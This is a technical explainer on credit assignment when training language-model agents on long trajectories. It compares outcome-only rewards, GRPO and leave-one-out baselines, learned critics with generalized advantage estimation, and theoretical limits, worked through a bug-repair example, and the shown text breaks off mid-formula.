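# Credit assignment over long agent trajectories: outcome rewards, process reward models and value baselines compared

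## Why a single final verdict is hard to learn from

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a task deserve credit or blame for how the task ended. It arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward. The problem is now pressing in the training of agents built on large language models. In these agents, the model writes text that ends in a command or tool call, the environment (a shell, a code repository, a website) executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes again. A turn is one complete output of the model before the environment replies.

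A trajectory is one whole attempt at a task: the task description, everything the agent wrote and did, and everything the environment returned. In the setup of *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent picks each action given the history so far, and the environment returns an observation. After at most $T$ turns, a verifier, which is a program or check that judges the final state, scores the result. For example, the agents that Wei, Pu and colleagues train in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) run shell commands, and hidden tests on the final state of the machine determine the score. This score is the outcome reward. It is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it is often the only feedback the agent gets.

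A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, but it has to cover a long trajectory. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 600 public coding-agent trajectories and found medians between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the harness (the software that runs the loop around the model). Larger models do not necessarily finish in fewer turns. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median attempt at a software repair took about 40 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and over 70 for a 550-billion-parameter model of the same family. The trajectories in *Interlock* (2026) average about 84,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and one in twenty exceeds 171,000. At the upper end, *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs at Alibaba in which a single attempt lasts hours and processes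 around a million tokens, although that figure counts the same context again each time the model rereads it.

Most of the text in a typical trajectory is tool output and instructions, which the agent didn't write. *TrajLong* (2026) uses only 22.5% of the tokens in its coding trajectories and 9.8% in its search trajectories as training targets. A single final verdict still applies to dozens of turns and thousands of tokens that the agent chose.

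The difficulty is older than language models. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, dates the first simulation of reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer to 1954, and Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named the credit-assignment problem. Minsky imagined a chess game that takes a million internal decisions to win. He argued that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and for anything harder he wanted success defined locally, by subgoals. Temporal-difference learning instead learns to predict the final result and corrects each prediction toward the next one, so a jump in the prediction marks a step that mattered. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, credited that approach to work by Barto, Sutton and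 Anderson in the 1980s, and set out REINFORCE, a family of learning rules that can do without a predictor. The version for tasks with one reward at the end, from which current training of language-model agents descends, was especially slow. Williams found this unsurprising because that version spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

### Value, advantage and a bug repair in four segments

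The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible next output, given the history so far. For a language model, $\theta$ is the network's weights. $h_t$ is the history at the start of turn $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent then takes, and $R(\tau)$ is the verifier's score on trajectory $\tau$. The return from any point is the total reward from there to the end. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted for delay, the return from every point is $R(\tau)$.

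Three quantities describe how well things are going, and Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define them for language-model agents as

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid h_t=h],\qquad Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid h_t=h,\,a_t=a],\qquad A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h).$$

The value $V$ is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from history $h$. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the probability of success. The action value $Q$ is the same expectation once the agent has committed to action $a$. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average at that point. All three depend on the policy. A more capable agent at the same point has a higher value, and an action with a large advantage for a weak agent may have little or none for a strong one.

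Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts to repair a bug. In one attempt, it finds the right file, makes a wrong edit, reads the failed test, and then writes a repair that passes. We can treat each of these four steps as a segment, a contiguous part of the trajectory that gets its own credit.

| Segment | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | True credit |
|---|---|---|---|
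| Finds the right file | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Makes a wrong edit | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Reads the failed test | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Writes the repair that passes | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The credits sum to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.4. The credits in any trajectory add up to $R(\tau)-V(h_0)$, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The verdict and the starting value therefore determine the total but not how it is split, and four credits of +0.15 would also sum to 0.6.

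The change in value after an action equals the action's advantage only if the environment's response is predictable. If a flaky test happens to pass, the value rises through luck, but the advantage excludes that luck because it averages over the possible responses. In the example, the responses are predictable, so the two are equal.

### From the verdict to a change in the weights

Training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce trajectory $\tau$. To find the direction in which $J$ increases, differentiate, using $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$:

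$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product: the chance of drawing this task, times the chance of each environment reply, times the policy's probability for each action. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. Everything else drops out, which leaves

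$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Each term in the sum is the direction in weight space that makes one of the agent's actions more probable. To train the agent, we sample some trajectories, multiply each trajectory's sum by its reward, average the results, and move the weights a small step in the resulting direction. This requires no model of the environment and no derivative of the verifier, so a test script can supply the reward. But the same number, $R(\tau)$, multiplies the term for every action in the trajectory.

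A baseline is a quantity subtracted from that number. Take any $b(h_t)$ that may depend on the history but not on the action under credit. Its contribution to the expected gradient at that step is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\,b(h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)=b(h_t)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)=b(h_t)\,\nabla 1=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1 whatever the weights are. So $R(\tau)-b(h_t)$ can replace $R(\tau)$ without changing the gradient on average. The condition matters. If $b$ depended on the action, it could not come out of the sum, and in general the expected gradient would shift.

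In the repair task, a baseline of 0.4 gives actions in successful attempts a weight of +0.6, which makes them more likely, and actions in failed attempts a weight of −0.4, which makes them less likely. Without a baseline, the weights are 1 and 0, so failed attempts contribute nothing to the update. Both schemes have the same expected gradient. Williams noted that the theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, although experiments strongly favored baselines that track recent reward.

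An obvious candidate is the value itself, $b(h_t)=V(h_t)$. The multiplier on an action then averages out to exactly its advantage, and the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

The true credits in the table are therefore valid multipliers. Training with them would move the weights in the same average direction as training on the final verdict alone, but single samples would stray less from that average. The true values aren't known during training, so they have to be estimated, for instance by a critic, a network that learns to predict them from outcomes.

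### Noise

The first cost of a lone verdict is statistical. Write $X_t$ for $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ and $H$ for the number of actions, and suppose that the average squared length of each $X_t$ is at most some constant $C$. Wei and colleagues bound the variance of the one-trajectory estimate $R(\tau)\sum_t X_t$ as follows. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so dropping it can only make the squared length larger. Given the history, each $X_t$ averages to zero (the same fact that makes baselines harmless), so the cross terms between different steps vanish. What remains is a sum of $H$ squared lengths:

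$$\mathrm{Var}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2\;\le\;CH.$$

Averaging over $B$ independent trajectories divides the variance by $B$. If the true gradient stays about the same size as tasks get longer, a task with ten times as many actions may need ten times as many attempts per update to estimate the gradient's direction equally reliably. $H$ can count either turns or tokens, because $C$ is larger for a turn, which offsets the smaller count.

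This is an upper limit, and it grows fairly slowly. If rewards arrived at every step and added up, the corresponding bound would grow as $H^3$. Wei and colleagues measured how close real gradients come to order $H$ in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They used the noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient, or roughly the batch size at which signal and noise are equal. When they lengthened the task from 5 actions to 200, a factor of 40, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum (a factor of about 41) and from 144 to 4,032 for the runner (about 28). Growth was therefore close to linear for the pendulum and somewhat slower for the runner. These tasks are tiny next to a software repair, so the constants should not be assumed to carry over. The evidence for language models is less direct, but Li, Xu and colleagues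 (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, attribute the collapse of training runs on long tasks to exploding gradient variance.

A constant baseline helps only a little here and does not change the growth with $H$. In the repair task, a baseline of 0.4 reduces the average squared multiplier from 0.4 to 0.24, or by 40%. When the agent succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, the reduction is only 5%.

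### Attribution

The other problem appears even in a single trajectory. If every segment of the successful repair is credited with the outcome reward minus the starting value, each one gets +0.6, so the wrong edit becomes more probable even though its true credit is −0.5.

A second attempt matches the first up to and including reading the failed test, but its repair fails. The true credits for the four steps are +0.3, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.6. The verdict gives all four −0.4, so training makes the agent less likely to find the right file. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the same problem on a larger scale, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

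These errors cancel in the long run. Of all attempts that reach the right file and then make this wrong edit, 20% succeed anyway, giving the edit a credit of +0.6, and 80% fail, giving it −0.4. The average is −0.2, so the edit becomes less likely. Its true credit is −0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the rise in value from finding the file, which happened before the edit and does not depend on it, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

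Cancellation needs many attempts that pass through the same decision, or one similar enough for the network to treat alike, but long trajectories branch at every turn. A constant baseline cannot substitute for those attempts, because it shifts all four multipliers by the same amount. Crediting the edit separately from the search before it requires a dense reward, which gives different segments of a trajectory different credit. But even a dense reward can mislead training. If a process reward model (a model that scores intermediate steps) gave the wrong edit a high score, it would add an error that more attempts would not necessarily remove.

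*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that outcome-only signals "grow uninformative as horizon grows". That seems right for each action, but it doesn't mean that outcome-only training must fail. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that such training can suffice for long interactive tasks, based on agents that averaged 42.5 turns per attempt. Averaging over many attempts works, but it requires a lot of sampling. The paper's main training run used 259,200 trajectories and about 2,690 GPU-hours, with 90 tasks per update and 32 attempts at each.

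### The unit that gets the credit

Credit can be assigned to the whole trajectory, to each turn, to each token, or to another segment, such as a single tool call or a fixed block of text. All of these are compatible with the policy gradient. As Ren and colleagues explain, a turn's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Crediting a turn means using the same multiplier for all its tokens. Tokens from the environment get no multiplier, because the policy did not choose them.

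Assigning credit to smaller units can in principle separate good from bad more exactly, but it also means estimating more numbers from the same verdict. Some evidence suggests that assigning credit by turn captures most of the differences in value. Ren and colleagues looked at a critic's predictions over 2,048 trajectories of a search agent and split the variation within each trajectory into differences between turns and differences inside them. In the median trajectory, 89.5% of the variation lay between turns. This result comes from one training run, and it describes a network's estimates of value, which may jump at turn boundaries partly because new tool output arrives there. Most tokens inside a turn probably have little effect on the outcome anyway.

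A segment can also span several turns. In the repair example, finding the right file might take ten turns of searching, several of them dead ends, and all ten would share the +0.3.

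## Giving every action the same outcome credit

The simplest way to train on a final verdict is to subtract a baseline from it and apply the result to everything the agent did. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this, and it gets its baseline by running the agent several times on the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm for math answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The established alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), used a critic that was typically about as large as the policy. That was expensive, and because the reward usually arrived only at the last token, it was hard to train a critic that was accurate at every token. GRPO uses an average instead:

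1. For each task, sample $G$ trajectories from the current policy.
2. Run the verifier on each one to get the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Use $\hat A_i$ as the multiplier for every token that the agent wrote in trajectory $i$, and update the weights.

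GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value at sampling. This limits the size of an update but does not divide credit among actions.

Suppose the agent attempts the bug repair five times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}\approx0.49$, so each success gets an advantage of $0.6/0.49\approx+1.22$ and each failure gets $-0.4/0.49\approx-0.82$. With pass/fail rewards, these two values depend only on the group's success rate $\hat p$. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the advantage as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for a failure. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

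In the successful repair from the previous section, all four steps get +1.22, including the wrong edit. Wang and colleagues describe this as treating the entire response as one action, chosen when the task arrives. They see this as a strength because it avoids noisy value estimates at intermediate points, and they state that the variance does not depend on length. The variance of the multiplier doesn't, but the variance of the gradient can still grow with the number of actions.

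### Leave-one-out means, standard deviations and length

The group mean includes the attempt under credit, so it depends on that attempt's actions and breaks the condition for a harmless baseline. Leave-one-out averages only the other attempts:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group. The right-hand side shows that the violation was minor. Including an attempt in its own baseline only shrinks the expected gradient, by a fifth for a group of five, and a larger learning rate would undo that.

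| Multiplier, for two successes in five | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| GRPO, with standard deviation | +1.22 | −0.82 |

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the standard deviation differs between tasks. In large groups, it is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a task with success rate $p$. The division therefore doubles the weight of a task that the agent solves half the time, and multiplies the weight of a task that it solves 5% or 95% of the time by about 4.6, so training no longer maximizes the average success rate. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division.

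The leave-one-out method that Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Long-MDR* to train a research agent over as many as 75 tool calls also gives every action the same outcome credit. They point out that its advantages keep the scale of the rewards. Two attempts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and two attempts whose rewards differ by 0.02 get +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. This becomes a problem when small extra rewards are added to the verdict.

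The method of averaging over tokens also matters when trajectories are long. *DeepSeekMath* averaged within each trajectory first, so a token in a long attempt counted for less than a token in a short one. Many later implementations average over all the tokens in the group, which gives long attempts more weight. If the two successful repairs take 40 turns each and the three failures take 100 each, the multipliers +0.6 and −0.4 average to zero over the attempts, but to −0.19 over the turns. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mismatch in a related algorithm and corrected it by centering the multipliers over the tokens that the agent wrote. This was the most effective of the changes they tested on simulated household tasks and on math with tools.

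### Why uniform credit can still teach

An action that raises the chance of success appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid\text{success})}{P(a)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid a)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

For example, suppose the agent begins half of its repairs by running the failing test, and succeeds in 50% of those attempts and 30% of the others. In 100 attempts, the 50 that begin with the test produce 25 successes and 25 failures, and the other 50 produce 15 successes and 35 failures. GRPO's multipliers add up to about $25\times1.22-25\times0.82\approx+10$ for running the test first and about −10 for starting some other way, so the agent learns to run the test first, although no single attempt showed that it helped.

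The signal is weak, however. The average credit per use is about +0.2, while individual credits are either +1.22 or −0.82, with a standard deviation of about 1. The standard error of the average falls to about 0.2, the size of the signal, after roughly 25 uses and to 0.1 after 100. An early step that changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points instead of 20 would need about a hundred times as many uses.

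Training on final results alone can also improve a model's ability to judge individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were rewarded only for their final judgment of a solution, but became better at locating its first wrong step. On agent trajectories, their average accuracy at locating that step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. These gains were smaller and less even than in math. The paper attributes this to a difference between the tasks: checking a math answer usually requires checking each step, whereas an agent may fail because it left something out or searched unproductively, without any one step being clearly wrong.

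### Step-level credit from shared prefixes

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that this kind of averaging happens even within one group. When several attempts begin with the same tokens, a shared token has the same log-probability gradient in each of them, so adding up the attempts multiplies that gradient by the sum of their advantages. This is the same as giving each copy of the token the average advantage of those attempts. GRPO therefore makes the same update as a process reward model that scores each step by the mean outcome of all attempts with the same beginning. The proof assumes that training averages over all the group's tokens and makes one update per batch.

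Five attempts at the repair task illustrate this. As before, two succeed. Attempts A and B are the two from the previous section. Both find the right file, make the wrong edit and read the failed test, but then A's repair passes and B's fails. Attempt C finds the right file, makes the right edit immediately and passes. Attempts D and E look in the wrong file and fail.

| Segment | Attempts that share it | Mean outcome | Effective multiplier |
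|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | A, B, C | 0.67 | +0.54 |
| Makes the wrong edit, reads the test | A, B | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Makes the right edit | C | 1 | +1.22 |
| Writes the repair that passes | A | 1 | +1.22 |
| Writes the repair that fails | B | 0 | −0.82 |

The wrong edit still gets positive credit, but much less than the right edit at the same point. If the policy chooses each edit about as often as it appears in this group, the wrong edit becomes less likely overall. Reading the test gets the same credit as the wrong edit, because no attempt branches off between them.

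How much this helps depends on how much text the attempts share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. But a group counts as overlapping even if two attempts share only their opening words. The shared portion grew sharply as training converged and answers became less varied.

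They did not measure this overlap in agents. It is probably common in the first turn or two, where many attempts list the same files, and rare after that, because the text has to match token for token. One different word in a search query or a different timestamp in a tool's output ends the shared prefix. In any case, the result is an identity, so the hidden process rewards add no information beyond the outcomes.

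The paper also criticizes GRPO for counting a beginning shared by many attempts once for each attempt. If most of those attempts fail, GRPO strongly discourages the beginning, even when it leads to the best result in the group. The proposed fix divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. This beat plain GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on math benchmarks, although the uncertainties were large, and in one of the four training setups plain GRPO ended up below the untrained model on average. The ordinary policy gradient also counts an action as often as the policy takes it, so the fix changes the expected gradient and may help by preserving exploration.

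### Uniform groups, repeated tasks and slow attempts

If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For $G$ independent attempts with success rate $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^G+p^G$. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32. At a success rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of 8.

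One common remedy, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, is to keep only groups with at least one success and one failure. This avoids empty updates, but the discarded attempts still use compute. At a 5% success rate and 8 attempts per group, training would have to run about three groups to keep one.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each attempt with a running value estimate for its task instead of with a group of other attempts, so a failure always gets some negative credit. For a task with a 5% success rate, though, that credit is only about −0.05 before scaling. Changing the baseline also can't fix the main problem with an all-fail group, which is that it contains no success to learn from.

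*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem by rewarding models only for producing an exact movie quote. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced the quote about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after a plateau of 40 updates. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Models first trained to avoid the quote also failed, so size may not explain the difference.

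On long tasks, agents succeed less often early in training, and each failure uses more compute. Tai and colleagues found that a weak research agent with a large budget of tool calls made long attempts and improved very slowly. They added guidance from a stronger model at the start and raised the budget in stages. A run that had the guidance but began with the full 75-call budget got worse with further training.

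The main benefit of a larger group is that it is more likely to contain both outcomes, but the same number of attempts then covers fewer tasks. A larger group improves the baseline only slightly. With leave-one-out, noise in the baseline raises the variance of the multiplier by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, an increase of 14% for 8 attempts and 3% for 32.

The slowest attempt in a group also delays the rest, because no attempt's advantage can be computed until all the rewards are in. *Pacemaker* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight in which seven attempts finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. In a batch of 64 groups, 48 were complete after 314 seconds, but the other 16 were not all complete until 501. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* that the problem worsens as groups grow. If one attempt in twenty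 is unusually slow, 34% of groups of 8 contain at least one slow attempt, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Their method adjusts the group size during training.

Training can continue without waiting for every attempt to finish, but then the policy changes while older attempts are still running, and their actions come from an outdated policy. *ThunderSync* (2026) avoids this by computing gradients as soon as their inputs are ready but updating the weights only once the whole batch is done. This uses the idle time, although the slowest attempt still determines when the next update can happen.

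### Whether outcome labels suffice in principle

These are problems with one family of algorithms. According to the theory, whether any algorithm can learn efficiently from final outcomes alone depends on what recurs in the data and how steps combine into an outcome.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of $n$ trajectories. Each step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the total. Their method finds the reward function whose sums best fit the totals, fills in the missing step rewards, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs them. The error in estimating a policy's performance is at most of order

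$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of state and action, between how often the policy of interest reaches that combination and how often the data do. With good coverage, losing the step rewards costs at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

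A reward function can fit a trajectory's total while making large errors that cancel, such as rewards that are too high early on and too low later. Fitting the totals reveals these errors only if many trajectories pass through the same state, because their beginnings and endings then occur in different combinations, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

A language-model agent's state is normally its entire history, which almost never recurs. Suppose a good policy always takes the right one of two actions, and the policy that collected the data takes it half the time. If all routes lead to the same state at each step, $C$ is 2. If the state records the whole route, $C$ is $2^H$ for $H$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that add tokens to a growing context, coverage of states essentially becomes coverage of whole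 trajectories. The favorable result therefore applies to agents only if different histories can be treated as the same state, for example because they leave the repository in the same condition.

This theorem also defines process supervision narrowly, as seeing the environment's own step rewards. In a repair scored only by a final test, those rewards are zero until the end, so revealing them would add nothing. A process reward model instead estimates how good each step was. For that case, Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best, while using action values can lead to a worse policy.

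Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only the outcome. When step rewards add up, seeing only the total multiplies the number of $H$-step trajectories needed by a factor of $H$, even in a simple chain with good coverage. When every step must succeed for the outcome to be 1, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, again with good coverage. If the policy that collected the data gets each step right half the time, only about one in a million 20-step trajectories succeeds, and the failures all carry the same label. Software repair is somewhere between these cases, since some steps are indispensable but agents can often recover from mistakes. An agent that already succeeds 40% of the time is far from the exponential case, though one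 that produces all-fail groups is much closer to it.

Even when an agent collects new data during training, guarantees for outcome rewards depend on assumptions. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards if some single distribution of data would cover every policy under consideration. They also show that outcome rewards can be inadequate even on very short tasks, using a two-step task in which the reward is a nonlinear function of $d$ features. An agent can learn this task from step rewards in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best policy, but the number of attempts grows exponentially in $d$ if it sees only outcomes.

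Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic about long trajectories because he assumes that each step blurs the effects of earlier ones. If only a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, the signal from an action taken $k$ steps before the end shrinks as $\eta^k$. With $n$ trajectories and initial signal strength $\Delta^2$, outcomes can identify good steps only within about $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps of the end. For 10,000 trajectories and a signal strength of 0.2, that is 47 steps at $\eta=0.85$ and 72 at $\eta=0.9$. More attempts at the same task help only a little because, if their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, they provide at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent attempts. Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which worsens exponentially with length in his setting.

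If later steps obscure an early action's effect on the outcome, the action also has little effect on the current policy's chance of success, so failing to credit it does little harm for now. The action may matter more once the agent handles the later steps reliably, but by then its effect should also be easier to detect.

The algorithms behind the positive results fit explicit reward functions, and Chen and colleagues also fit value functions. GRPO instead relies entirely on averaging over attempts to separate good steps from bad. The positive results therefore do not show that GRPO learns efficiently, even where their assumptions hold.

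## Value baselines learned from final outcomes

A group average supplies one baseline for a whole attempt. A critic supplies a new one at every step, and it can learn from the same final verdicts. When an attempt ends, training labels every prefix of it (the history up to some point) with the attempt's outcome, and the network regresses on those labels:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\sum_i\sum_t\big(V_\phi(h_{i,t})-R_i\big)^2.$$

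Here $\phi$ is the critic's weights, $h_{i,t}$ is the history of attempt $i$ at step $t$, and $R_i$ is that attempt's final reward.

Attempts A and B at the bug repair match until the agent has read the failed test, so the critic trains on that prefix once with A's label of 1 and once with B's label of 0. If 60% of all attempts that reach this point succeed, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.6, which is the true value. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) instead uses a classification loss for pass/fail rewards. The same prediction minimizes the average of this loss, and the paper reports a small improvement over squared error in early experiments.

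All the prefixes of one attempt have the same label, so the critic can't learn from attempt A alone that the wrong edit was a mistake. It can only learn that from other attempts, in which histories ending in similar edits tend to fail. An agent's exact history almost never recurs, so this depends on how well the network generalizes. A 60-turn attempt also provides 60 labeled turns but only one independent label. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a critic has to do two difficult things: recognize progress toward a correct solution, which the policy itself is still learning to do, and predict how a changing policy will continue.

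A critic can provide a baseline for a single attempt at a task, and it can apply what it learned on one task to another.

### Between the actual outcome and the next prediction

The temporal-difference error compares consecutive predictions:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last step, where it equals $R$, and the value after the last step is zero. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in language-model training. If the value predictions are perfect, the four errors in the successful repair equal its true credits. Using the prediction $V(h_{t+1})$ in place of the actual final reward is called bootstrapping.

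Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the current error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per step:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed this formula and used it to teach simulated robots to run. When the only reward comes at the end and $D$ steps remain, counting the current one, it can be rewritten as

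$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}V(h_{t+k})+\lambda^{D-1}R-V(h_t).$$

The credit is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual outcome, minus the critic's current prediction. Raising $\lambda$ moves weight from the predictions to the outcome.

The first three columns of credits below use values from a perfect critic. In the last column, the critic estimates a 0.8 chance of success after the wrong edit, when the true chance is 0.2.

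| Segment | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0$, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Makes a wrong edit | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Reads the failed test | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Writes the repair that passes | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the credit is $R-V(h_t)$. The wrong edit still gets positive credit, because the attempt succeeded and success was not certain when the agent made the edit. Reading the test gets twice its true credit, because the wrong edit had lowered the baseline.

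These credits are right on average, though. The edit gets +0.3 in the 20% of attempts that make it and succeed, and −0.7 in the 80% that make it and fail, for an average of −0.5. A constant baseline of 0.4 gave an average of −0.2. The value baseline also reduces noise. Over all the edits the agent might make after finding the file, the average squared multiplier is 0.30 with the constant baseline and 0.21 with the value baseline of 0.7.

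At $\lambda=0$ with a perfect critic, the wrong edit gets −0.5 whether or not the attempt later succeeds. If the critic overrates the edit, the edit instead gets +0.1 in every attempt, and the step that uncovers the mistake gets −0.2. More attempts do not correct this unless the critic improves. The four credits still add up to 0.6, so the error cannot be detected from their sum.

The same mistaken critic does much less harm at $\lambda=1$. The advantage estimate for reading the test then averages −0.2 instead of +0.4, but the estimates for all other actions available at that point also drop by 0.6. The expected gradient therefore stays the same, and the critic's error only adds noise.

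A critic used only as a baseline therefore reduces noise, and it leaves the training objective unchanged however bad its predictions are. Separating the wrong edit from the good steps within a single attempt requires bootstrapping, and then the credit is only as accurate as the critic. Schulman and colleagues write that $\lambda<1$ "introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate". They considered bias worse than variance, because an algorithm with biased gradients can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Every learned critic is somewhat inaccurate, so choosing $\lambda$ means deciding how much bias to accept for less noise.

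### Explained variance

The usual measure of a critic's accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Explained variance is 0 for a critic that predicts a constant, 1 for one whose predictions always match the outcome, and negative for one that does worse than a constant. Even a critic with perfect value estimates normally scores below 1, because the outcome is still uncertain at most points in a trajectory. At $\lambda=1$, the difference $R-V$ is also the multiplier in the policy update, so explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the multiplier's variance.

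Explained variance is a poor measure of step-by-step credit. Suppose the agent solves half of its tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.1 throughout every attempt at the first kind of task and 0.9 throughout every attempt at the second has an explained variance of 0.64. Its temporal-difference errors are zero except at the last step.

The number can also be misleading if the critic's training target contains its own predictions. With bootstrapping, the standard target is

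$$\hat V_t=\hat A_t+V_{\text{old}}(h_t),$$

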